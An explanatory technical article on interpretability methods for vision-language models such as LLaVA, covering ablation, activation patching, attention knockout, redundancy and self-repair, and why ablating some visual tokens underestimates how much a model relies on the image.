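# Redundant visual tokens and self-repair: why partial ablation underestimates how much a vision-language model relies on the image

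## How a vision-language model carries an image, and how reliance on it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. A common design joins an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of vectors, to a separately trained language model, which processes those vectors together with the words of a question. Such a model can sometimes guess a plausible answer from context alone, so researchers want to know how much a given answer relies on the picture. They usually disturb a part of the network that carries image information and check whether the answer changes. A large change is fairly easy to interpret, but a small one is not, because the same evidence may also be elsewhere in the network, or later parts of the network may make up for the loss.

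*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is difficult to measure a model's reliance on an image. The experiment used LLaVA 1.5, an openly available VLM whose language model receives each image as 576 vectors, called visual tokens. Neo and colleagues kept a photograph only if the model identified a certain object in the original and failed to identify it once noise covered the object, so every answer depended on the object's pixels. They asked the model "Is there a [object] in this image?" When they overwrote 250 randomly chosen visual tokens (43%) with an average vector that holds nothing specific to the photograph and asked again, no answer changed from "yes" to "no".

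The zero is partly explained by the small size of the objects, which covered about 13 tokens on average, so most of the 250 tokens showed something else. Still, a random draw of that size should include five or six of the 13, and the answers didn't change. The zero is also less reliable than it looks. The percentages given for LLaVA 1.5 on this test are all consistent with a sample of about 40 images, although 4,318 passed the filter, and a second model, LLaVA-Phi, changed its answer in 1.84% of cases. When the request was to describe the image, the same 250-token ablation made LLaVA 1.5 drop the object from its description 24% of the time. The overwritten tokens therefore mattered somewhat, but yes/no answers were too coarse a measure to detect this, so the zero doesn't support the idea that the model barely uses the image.

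### The path of an image through LLaVA

LLaVA 1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, resizes a picture to 336 by 336 pixels and passes it to an encoder called CLIP ViT-L/14. The encoder cuts the picture into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. It then updates these vectors over 24 layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each vector take in information from any other, whether earlier or later in the sequence. By the last layer, the vector for the patch showing a dog's ear also holds information from other patches. Information about the dog may therefore already be spread across many vectors before the language model processes them.

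A small network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors. The first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplied each vector by a single trained matrix, while LLaVA 1.5 uses a two-layer network. The projector handles each vector separately, so it turns 576 vectors into 576 visual tokens. These tokens are the same size as word vectors, but Neo and colleagues note that decoding them through the vocabulary at this stage produces nothing meaningful.

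The visual tokens go before the text, and the language model processes the whole sequence. The language model is Vicuna, which has 32 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Its attention is causal, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Because the image comes first, the question cannot affect the visual tokens, and the model processes them identically whether the user asks about the bed or the curtains. The words of the question can draw on the visual tokens, and the last position can draw on everything. The model computes its next word from the vector at that last position, so image evidence must reach it either directly from the visual tokens or through positions in between.

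At each position the language model keeps a running vector, known as the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at layer *l* as a plain sum:

x(*l*) = x(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*)

Here a(*l*) is the output of the attention sublayer and m(*l*) is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network. The attention sublayer has several heads, each of which computes its own weights over the available positions, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. Because every component adds to the same sum, a contribution persists unless something later cancels it. Later components can respond to damage because each layer computes its output from the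 current sum, and a disturbance in an early layer therefore changes the input of every layer after it.

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) divides VLMs into a projection family, which includes LLaVA, and a cross-attention family, in which dedicated layers let the text vectors draw on image features. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8 of the 40 layers in Llama-3.2-Vision are cross-attention layers. Its image features are not in the same sequence as the words, so researchers have to block or replace them at those layers. Most interpretability work has studied the projection family, and its results may not carry over to the cross-attention family.

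### Three ways to disturb the evidence

Neo and colleagues also compiled 100 images with specific questions, such as "What is on the bed?" They began the model's reply with "It is a", so the next word had to be the answer, for example "dog" if the photograph showed a dog on the bed.

**Ablation** replaces an internal activation with a value that lacks its specific information. To ablate the dog's visual tokens, researchers overwrite the vectors at the patches that show the dog. Neo and colleagues used the average visual token over 50,000 photographs, because visual tokens have unusually large norms and an average keeps the replacement in their usual range. Others use zeros, and the choice of replacement can hide or exaggerate an effect. Components such as attention heads can also be ablated. Wang and colleagues replaced a single head's output with the average output of the other heads in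 its layer, then recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed.

**Activation patching** replaces an internal activation with the one the model computed on another input. It takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda call clean, corrupted and patched in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). The clean run uses the photograph of the dog, and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses the same photograph with a cat in the dog's place. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the stored activation from the clean run. If the answer shifts from "cat" towards "dog", that head carries information about which animal is on the bed.

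The cat activation can also be put into the dog run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the earlier direction denoising, and they stress that the two are not mirror images. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary in the intact run. If two heads both deliver "dog", either is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a researcher who only noises heads one at a time will miss both.

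Patching is more selective than ablation. Ablating a token removes all the information it held, including the fact that there is a bed. Patching between the dog and cat photographs changes only what differs between them, so patching components that represent the bed, which is in both, doesn't affect the result. Studies of VLMs create the corrupted run in several ways. Wang and colleagues edit one region of the image and keep only cases where the edit makes the model's answer wrong, while Liu, Zhong and colleagues add noise to all visual tokens until accuracy falls to chance.

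**Attention knockout** blocks chosen tokens from attending to certain others. The model computes attention weights by passing scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. Setting the score between two positions to minus infinity makes the weight between them zero. In the bed example, one would stop the last position from attending to the dog's visual tokens over a window of layers. The dog's tokens stay intact and other positions can still attend to them, so the intervention tests one path the information can take without removing the information itself.

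Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout for text. With prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. When a knockout has little effect, the blocked route may be unimportant, but the information may also have moved before the blocked layers or reached the last position through another position.

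### Total effect, indirect effect and restoration score

To compare interventions, researchers need something finer than "the answer changed". A language model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For the dog and cat photographs, the logit difference is

Δ = logit("dog") − logit("cat")

Three quantities follow from it. The total effect is how far the corrupted input moves Δ. The indirect effect of a component C is how far a patch to C alone moves it back. The restoration score is the second as a share of the first:

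TE = Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupted)

IE(C) = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

R(C) = IE(C) / TE

A score of 0 means the patch transferred none of the difference between the two runs, and a score of 1 means it transferred all of it. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | logit "dog" | logit "cat" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph (clean) | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Cat photograph (corrupted) | 4.0 | 9.0 | −5.0 |
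| Cat photograph, one head's output from the dog run | 5.5 | 8.0 | −2.5 |
| Dog photograph, the same head's output from the cat run | 8.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The total effect is 5.0 − (−5.0) = 10. Denoising the head raises Δ from −5.0 to −2.5, so its indirect effect is 2.5 and its restoration score is 0.25. Noising the same head in the clean run lowers Δ by 1.0, a tenth of the total effect. The head therefore looks 2.5 times as important under denoising as under noising. Neither patch changes which animal the model would name, so counting changed answers would show no effect in either case.

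Some researchers compute the same effects on the probability of the right answer, a method described in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) that goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, because components add to the residual stream and so their contributions to the logits also roughly add up. Probabilities distort this, since an extra 2 points on a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a restoration. Looking at both logits separately helps detect this. In the invented example, the logit for "dog" did rise.

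The restoration score is unreliable when its denominator is small. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* found that using weak noise as the corruption produced total effects so small that indirect effects were hard to make out. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applies a similar score to text-only models. It reports values above 1, where the patched run overshoots the clean one, and caps extreme values because some denominators are close to zero.

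The total effect also depends on what replaces the original image. Swapping the dog for a cat measures reliance on which animal is there. Swapping the whole photograph for an unrelated one also removes the bed, and will generally give a different number. Total visual reliance is the change in output when everything the image contributes is removed or changed, so it always depends on the replacement image and the metric.

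### Small effects and small reliance

A researcher underestimates reliance by treating the small effect of a partial intervention as the measure of how much the model uses the image, when removing all the evidence would have had a larger effect. In the invented example, corrupting one head has an effect of 1.0, while changing the photograph has an effect of 10. The yes/no test of Neo and colleagues included only cases where covering the object changed the model's answer, and overwriting 250 random tokens changed 0% of those answers.

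The smaller figure correctly measures what the model loses when this one part fails and the rest works normally, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the whole image. A small effect can also reflect low reliance, since the disturbed part may be irrelevant or the model may be answering from the question. The partial result alone can't show which explanation is right.

Redundancy and self-repair both cause partial ablation to underestimate reliance on the image, but in different ways. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes them with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so removing one thrower at a time shows no effect for either. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to redundancy,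 where several carriers hold the same usable evidence at the same time. In the other version, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's reaches it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead. This is called preemption, and backup components in neural networks are a case of it.

In the bed example, redundancy would mean that two visual tokens both hold "dog". Overwriting one leaves the other unchanged, so the component that draws on both still has enough evidence. Self-repair would mean that a later head, which normally contributes almost nothing, starts to write "dog" into the last position once the head that usually does so is removed. Recording what the remaining carriers contribute before and after the ablation distinguishes the two, because those contributions change under self-repair but not under pure redundancy.

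Mueller holds that single ablations will find the primary cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates incompletely, since a perfect backup would leave the output unchanged and hide the primary cause too. In the language-model cases that Heimersheim and Nanda discuss, the backup made up for roughly 70% of the lost contribution, so ablating the original component had a much smaller but still visible effect.

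Redundancy and self-repair can also occur together. If half of the dog's tokens are overwritten, the other half still encodes the dog, and later attention heads may shift more of their attention to those remaining tokens. Knockout forces such a shift because the softmax spreads the blocked weight over the remaining positions.

It is less clear how common strict redundancy is than the rock example suggests. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when one effect has several causes, they usually add up, so each makes a measurable contribution. Liu, Zhong and colleagues have since found, in all five VLMs they tested, that restoring a group of components together has a much smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects, and they interpret this as redundancy. But individual effects can also overlap without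 a second copy of the evidence, because restoring an early component also cleans up the input to the later components that it feeds.

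## Why removing one carrier of shared evidence shows little effect

Suppose two visual tokens, *a* and *b*, both hold "dog", and the model needs only one of them to name the animal on the bed. Let D(S) be the damage from ablating a set S of carriers, where a carrier can be a token, an attention head or a whole route, and damage means the fall in the logit difference between "dog" and "cat". In the invented example with the two photographs, losing all information about which animal is there costs 10. So

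D(a) = 0, D(b) = 0, D(a, b) = 10

A researcher who ablates the tokens one at a time gets two zeros, exactly as for two tokens that show the wall. The pairwise interaction captures what those single tests miss:

I(a, b) = D(a, b) − D(a) − D(b)

The interaction here is 10. A positive interaction means that removing both carriers causes a larger drop than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, as happens when they share evidence. If each carrier makes its own contribution, the interaction is zero. If the model needs both, removing either one causes a drop of 10 and removing the other as well causes no further drop, so the interaction is −10.

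Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a positive interaction in text-only models that judge statements true or false. In three of their four models, a pair of neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They gradually weakened the signal in these neurons and measured how units in later layers responded. Weakening both neurons slightly produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to weakening each one alone. Their explanation is that when only one neuron is weakened, the other still carries part of the signal.

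With more than two carriers, pairs aren't enough. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a standard inclusion-exclusion formula, the Möbius transform, to define an interaction for every set T:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) D(A), summed over all subsets A of T

The damage from ablating S is then the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S. For a single carrier, I is its own effect. For three interchangeable copies, all single effects and pairwise interactions are zero, and the three-way term equals the full damage of 10. With twelve copies, only the twelve-way term is nonzero, so ablating eleven or fewer of them shows no damage.

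Ablating more of a model isn't always a better measure either. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Ablating the 26 heads that earlier work had linked to this task lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 4.75, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Once the 26 are gone, the combined effect of the other heads favours the wrong name, so ablating them too raises the logit difference a little.

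### Twelve sufficient tokens among 576

Suppose 12 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens hold "dog" and any one of them suffices. A researcher ablates 250 tokens at random, and the answer fails only if all 12 are among them. The chance that the draw includes a given one of the 12 is 250/576. If it does, 249 ablated places remain among 575 tokens for the next one, and so on:

P = (250/576) × (249/575) × … × (239/565) ≈ 0.000038

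The answer breaks only if the ablation removes all 12 tokens that carry the evidence, and the chance of that is about 4 in 100,000. On average, the ablation removes about five of the 12, and it misses all of them in only about one draw in a thousand. To have an even chance of breaking the answer, the researcher would have to ablate about 544 of the 576 tokens.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one token is enough:

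| Intact tokens the model needs, out of the 12 | Chance that ablating 250 random tokens breaks the answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 22% |
| 12 | 99.9% |

A small experiment can't distinguish between the upper rows. With 40 images, a model that needed four of the 12 tokens would still show no failures in about a third of experiments. So finding no changed answers doesn't show that a single token is enough, though it would be strong evidence that the model doesn't need six.

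The toy model leaves out several effects. The encoder may have spread evidence about the dog to tokens outside the 12, which would make the answer harder to break, while the replacement vectors may disturb the vision-language model, which would make it easier. The toy model also assumes that the 12 tokens are interchangeable, which is unlikely because one may encode the ear and another the tail, and that the rest of the network works as before when some are removed. It applies only to scattered ablations, since ablating the dog's region would remove all 12 tokens at once, if the researcher knew where they were.

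### Noising misses shared evidence and denoising misses joint dependence

Noising token *a* in a clean run measures D(a). If *a* and *b* are the only carriers, denoising *a* in a fully damaged run leaves only *b* damaged, so the gain is D(a, b) − D(b). Subtracting the noising effect, D(a), from this gain gives I(a, b).

| Relation between *a* and *b* | Noising *a* | Noising both | I(a, b) | Denoising *a* |
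|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices (OR) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The model needs both (AND) | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Each adds 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Heimersheim and Nanda make this argument with logic gates in their guide to activation patching. They associate OR gates with parallel components, such as redundant backup heads, and AND gates with serial ones, where a later head needs an earlier head's output.

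Denoising can also miss earlier steps in a circuit, which they illustrate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its stored activation already reflects clean versions of everything before it. In a VLM, restoring a late activation can likewise bring the answer back without showing where in the image the evidence was.

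Denoising and noising can give very different results in a real model. One of the heads that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small copies the right name to the output. Denoising gave it an effect of 2.575, the highest of all 144 heads, while noising gave it 0.294, ranking it twelfth. They show that the gap arises because later layers respond non-linearly, and that its size is limited by how far the corruption moves the head and the rest of the network. When the clean and corrupted sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the task with Mary and John, where the sentences differed more, the correlation fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. By the same reasoning, denoising and noising should agree better when the corruption is a small edit to a photograph than when it is noise over the whole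 image.

A larger effect under denoising than under noising suggests that a component is redundant, but it doesn't show which other component carries the same evidence. Four heads known as backups for the name-copying heads had this gap. But ablating the name-copying heads hardly changed how much three of these backups mattered, so whatever those three overlap with is elsewhere in the network.

Noising and denoising each miss some connections between components, so Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) run both in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. In GPT-2 small, removing one connection from an AND group did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one from an OR group did little. The OR result is partly built into the method, since a connection is labelled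 OR only if noising has missed it. Better support is that the connections in an OR group came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while AND groups combined different functions. The labels also depend on keeping the two searches the same size, because otherwise additive connections end up in the wrong group.

Researchers saw the OR pattern in image classifiers before they studied it in VLMs. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for minimal sets of image patches that let a convolutional network classify a picture confidently. A typical image had about two such sets with no patch in common, and about five if two sets could share one patch. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the consequence in some images, where removing a small patch did not lower the network's confidence even though that patch alone was enough for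 the classification. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar relation between the image and the text positions in VLMs.

The table also explains why Liu and colleagues found that restoring a group of components in a VLM has a much smaller effect than the sum of the individual effects. They used denoising, in which each of two redundant carriers restores 10 by itself and the two together still restore only 10. Under noising, the same redundancy makes the joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects.

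### Metrics that stay flat while the evidence shrinks

A coarse metric can make evidence look redundant when it isn't. Suppose ten carriers each add 1 to the logit difference between "dog" and "cat", which is −5 without any of them and 5 with all ten. The effects of removing carriers are then additive, so every interaction is zero. The probabilities below assume that "dog" and "cat" are the only possible answers.

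| Carriers ablated | Logit difference | Probability of "dog" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.3% | dog |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | dog |
| 2 | 3 | 95.3% | dog |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% | dog |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | tie |
| 6 | −1 | 26.9% | cat |

Removing any four carriers leaves the model's top answer unchanged, although its lead falls from 5 to 1. Accuracy over many images also misses this drop, since it only counts top answers. The probability of the right answer does fall, but only by about 1 percentage point when the first carrier is removed, compared with 23 points for the fifth. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the log probability also levels off once the right answer is on top. They advise researchers to compute several metrics, which takes little extra work once the model has run, and to reserve metrics that only register a changed answer for confirming a circuit they have already found.

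A continuous metric removes this threshold effect but doesn't reveal real redundancy, because the logit difference still stays at 5 if *b* fully replaces *a*.

Gradients have both problems. Many methods use them to avoid running thousands of separate ablations, calculating how fast the output would change if each activation changed slightly. With two possible answers, the gradient of one answer's probability P with respect to the logit difference is P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when the answers are tied and 0.0066 when "dog" leads by 5, so every carrier looks about 38 times less important at that lead than at a tie.

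Redundancy can also cancel the gradient inside attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with three positions, whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is the weighted sum, 1. Blocking the first position moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Blocking both moves the weight to the third position and the output drops to 0. For an output *z*, the gradient with respect to the attention score *a* of position *j* is

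∂z/∂a(j) = s(j) × Σ s(k) × (g(j) − g(k)), summed over all other positions k

where s is the attention weight and g is how strongly *z* responds to weight on that position. The first two positions have the same g and the third has no weight, so every term is zero. In a real model the values are similar rather than identical, and the gradient is small rather than zero.

Gradient methods therefore can't substitute for joint tests. According to Chen and colleagues, gradient-based searches that use noising find none of the connections in an OR gate, whereas a search that removes connections one after another keeps one of them, and which one depends on the order. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a backup completely inactive in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on those three quantities can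 distinguish the two.

### Averaging over subsets

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids the zeros by measuring a carrier's effect after many different sets of other carriers have already gone. With *n* carriers, and with the weights that *Additive Models Explained* (2025) gives, the value of carrier *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [D(S ∪ {i}) − D(S)], summed over all sets S without i

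This equals the average damage from removing *i* when we remove all the carriers one by one in random order. With the 12 sufficient tokens, removing a token does damage only if it is the last of the 12 to go, which happens in 1/12 of the orders. Each of them therefore gets 10/12, or about 0.83, and the other 564 tokens get 0. These values add up to the full damage of 10, whereas the damage from the 576 single ablations adds up to 0.

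The averaging corrects the amount of credit but doesn't show the reason for it. Two carriers get 5 each whether either one suffices, the model needs both, or each adds 5 independently. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a version of this for two identical models, which share the credit equally although either one is dispensable. To distinguish the cases, researchers need interaction values for pairs or larger sets, such as the Shapley interaction index that *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes.

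The number of ablations grows quickly as more tokens are removed together. With 576 visual tokens there are 576 single ablations, 165,600 pairs and about 32 million triples. An exact Shapley value needs D for all 2^576 subsets, a number with 174 digits. Researchers can sample random removal orders instead, but each order takes 576 runs of the model, and most of the useful information comes late in the order. With 12 sufficient copies, the last copy is on average about the 533rd token removed, when little of the image is left.

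Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* that heavily masked images are unlike anything the model was trained on. They study CLIP-type encoders, which score how well an image matches a text. To limit the problem, they can set a high probability of keeping each token, so that most of the input stays intact. But this makes a large set of tokens with the same evidence harder to detect, because they are rarely all masked at once. With 12 such tokens, this happens in one sample out of 4,096 if each token has a 50% chance of being masked, and in one out of a trillion if the chance is 10%. Even scoring pairs takes a lot of computation, since 196 image tokens and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues may therefore first select the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores. When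 many tokens hold the same evidence, each has a small score and may not be selected.

A researcher who already knows one group of carriers can ask a narrower question that takes much less computation to answer. Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, ablates each remaining component once with that group intact and once with it removed, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of components.

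## How object information spreads over patch tokens

In the toy model with 12 sufficient tokens, by assumption, ablating the dog's own patches removes all the evidence for a dog. But in a real vision-language model, attention in the encoder may already have copied some of that evidence to tokens whose patches show no part of the dog.

Take a patch *p* that shows only the blanket beside the dog. Leaving out normalisation, one attention head changes its vector to

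x′(p) = x(p) + Σ A(p, j) W x(j), summed over all patches j

Here A(p, j) is the attention weight from *p* to patch *j*, and the trained matrix W determines which features the head copies. If *p* gives a weight of 0.1 to each of three patches on the dog, those patches supply 30% of the mixture that the head adds at *p*. In the next layer, a patch farther away can get some of this information indirectly by attending to *p*, or directly by attending to the dog, since distance does not limit attention. The head adds to the vector at *p* without removing anything from the vectors on the dog, so the information ends up in more places. How far it spreads depends on the weights the encoder learned, so researchers have to measure it.

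### Ablating an object and its surroundings

Neo and colleagues measured how object information spreads around small objects. They took photographs from COCO, a large annotated collection, in which the object covered 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels and appeared only once, with at most two other annotated objects in the picture. They kept only the photographs on which the model failed once noise covered the object, which left 4,318 images.

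They replaced the tokens at the object's patches with the average visual token, then repeated this with one and two rings of neighbouring tokens added. For descriptions, they checked whether the object's name still appeared word for word. They also tested the yes/no question and the open question on the 100 hand-picked images. The table gives the share of correct answers that each ablation made wrong. The token counts are averages for the first two columns.

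| Ablated tokens | LLaVA 1.5, description | LLaVA 1.5, yes/no | LLaVA 1.5, open question | LLaVA-Phi, description | LLaVA-Phi, yes/no | LLaVA-Phi, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| Object and one ring (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% | 83% | 86% | 96% |
| Object and two rings (60) | 77% | 64% | 92% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 100 at random | 7% | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0.2% | 8% |
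| 250 at random | 24% | 0% | 17% | 21% | 2% | 15% |

The original table's caption incorrectly equates a lower percentage with a greater impact. The percentages are losses, according to both the column headings and the text, so a higher percentage means a greater impact.

Removing every token on the object left 85% of LLaVA 1.5's yes/no answers unchanged. Also removing a ring of about 21 neighbouring tokens more than tripled the number of answers that changed. If the LLaVA 1.5 figures come from about 40 images, that number rose from 6 to 20, a difference too large to put down to chance. The further rise from 20 to 25 with a second ring is less certain. LLaVA-Phi's yes/no figures, which are consistent with a sample of 488, show the same jump with the first ring and a smaller one with the second.

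The ring probably matters because its tokens hold information that the encoder copied from the object itself, rather than context such as a table edge that makes a cup likely. When noise covered the object, that context was still in the picture, but the model failed.

It's less clear whether they hold the same evidence as the object's tokens or different evidence, because Neo and colleagues never ablated a ring alone. With damage measured in percentage points of broken yes/no answers, the interaction between object and ring is

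I(object, ring) = 51 − 15 − D(ring) = 36 − D(ring)

If removing the ring alone breaks almost no answers, the interaction is close to 36 percentage points and the two groups of tokens can largely substitute for each other. If it breaks 36% of answers, the two groups contribute independently. The first outcome seems more likely because the object's tokens would still be there, but nobody has reported the result of removing the ring alone.

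The location of the ablated tokens matters far more than their number. Ablating 250 random tokens broke no yes/no answers in LLaVA 1.5, even though a draw of that size includes about 14 or 15 of the 33 tokens in the object's neighbourhood, more than the object itself occupies. The other 19 or so, scattered over the same area, were apparently enough for a "yes". Neo and colleagues also ablated the tokens with the highest scores under integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients while the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real one. Ablating 40 of these did less damage than ablating the object and one ring of tokens around it. Part of the reason may be that gradient scores are low for evidence that several tokens share.

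### The gap between covering pixels and ablating tokens

The filter kept only images on which the model failed when noise covered the object. On these images, ablating the object's tokens broke 15% of yes/no answers and 33% of descriptions. Noise removes the object before the encoder runs, so no patch can pick up information about it. Token ablation happens after the encoder runs, so it leaves intact any copies of that information outside the ablated positions. The most natural explanation for the gap is that these copies were often enough to keep the answer correct.

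The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because Neo and colleagues don't say which prompt they used for the filter. If they used the yes/no question, the 15% compares directly with 100%. If they asked for a description, LLaVA 1.5 might have answered "yes" to the yes/no question even on some covered images, because VLMs sometimes affirm an object that merely fits the scene. Some of the surviving "yes" answers would then be guesses, and the fairer comparison would be 33% of descriptions against 100%. The gap is large in both cases.

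The other problem is that the encoder copies features of a noisy patch into its surroundings, just as it copies features of a dog, so covering the pixels may also damage context that token ablation leaves alone. This could cause some of the model's failures on the covered images, in which case the gap would overstate how much evidence had spread. For descriptions, the strict word match makes the gap understate the spread. It counts a model that writes "puppy" instead of "dog" as having lost the object, which makes token ablation look more damaging than it was.

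### Removing one token or nine

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Intermediate States*, tried the smallest possible ablation. They replaced a single visual token of LLaVA-Next, a successor to LLaVA 1.5, with the language model's padding vector and compared the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer, skipping articles. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions M and N with average Q = (M + N)/2, it is

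JSD(M, N) = ½ KL(M, Q) + ½ KL(N, Q)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With natural logarithms, JSD is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For most patches, removing one token gave a value between 0.000001 and 0.00001. Yang and colleagues worried that numbers this small might contain rounding errors, and they stopped using the test.

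Instead they removed squares of nine tokens from the whole image. To give each token its own score, they also ran the language model on the nine tokens alone and replaced the middle one. The final score adds the divergence from this second test to 16 times the divergence from the first. It averaged about 0.004 over 6,400 patches from 100 images. Since the score counts the first divergence 16 times, removing nine tokens from the full image can't have caused an average divergence above 0.004/16, or 0.00025. That limit is at least 25 times the usual effect of a single token, but still a very small change in the output. Nine-token regions differ enough for researchers to rank them, but on average they carry little that the rest of the image lacks.

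In a picture of soup, when the language model received only the nine tokens centred on one patch, replacing the middle token lowered the logit for "Soup" by about 3.5. When the model received the whole image, removing all nine lowered that logit by about 0.3, although this region had one of the largest effects in the picture. A token's effect therefore depends on whether other soup tokens are available. The nine-token input is unlike anything in the model's training, so 3.5 is only a rough guide to the information the token holds.

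Yang and colleagues also gave the language model one visual token at a time and asked what it showed, repeating the token 24 times because LLaVA-Next often refused to answer otherwise. In one picture, several separate patches on carrots each produced the word "Carrot" with about 80% confidence. Each patch was sufficient alone, as each input to an OR gate would be under denoising. Most tokens are less clear. The top word's probability averaged about 24%, so many tokens need their neighbours to be recognisable.

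Attention weights are a convenient but poor guide to which tokens to ablate. The patch in the soup received about a tenth as much attention from the text as another patch in the same picture, but removing it, or the region around it, changed the output more. Across the 6,400 patches, neither the score nor the single-token confidence fell as attention fell. Some blank background patches, which the next section explains, received at least a hundred times as much attention as the carrot patches. An experimenter who ablates only the most attended tokens may therefore remove little evidence and conclude that the model hardly uses the image.

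### Why surviving a pruning test does not make the removed tokens useless

Pruning methods delete visual tokens to save computation, and people often take their results as evidence that most of the tokens do nothing. Yang and colleagues report how LLaVA-Next performs with 64 of its 576 visual tokens, chosen at random or by a method that removes tokens resembling known uninformative ones. POPE has yes/no questions about whether an object is present, MMBench has multiple-choice questions, and RealWorldQA has questions about everyday scenes. The NoCaps column shows scores for the content of captions.

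| Visual tokens kept | POPE | MMBench | RealWorldQA | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 83.9 | 72.2 | 56.2 | 16.1 |
| 64 at random | 76.7 | 59.2 | 46.7 | 13.5 |
| 64 selected | 80.8 | 66.6 | 54.6 | 15.1 |

Deleting 89% of the tokens at random lowers the POPE score by 7 points. Guessing would score about 50, so the model keeps nearly four fifths of its margin over chance. The score also depends on which tokens are kept. In LLaVA 1.5, keeping the 64 tokens that receive the most attention from the last text token gives 69.3 on POPE, while the selection by Yang and colleagues gives 79.9.

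Newer methods remove more tokens. *OccamToken* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cuts the 2,880 tokens that LLaVA-NeXT uses for high-resolution images to about 40 and keeps over 93% of the original accuracy.

These results show that a small subset of the tokens is often sufficient, but the test does not examine whether the intact model ignores the deleted tokens, so we cannot conclude that they were unused. In the two-token example, the model gives the same answer when either token is deleted. If this proved that the deleted token was useless, both tokens would be useless, and the model would have no evidence for its answer.

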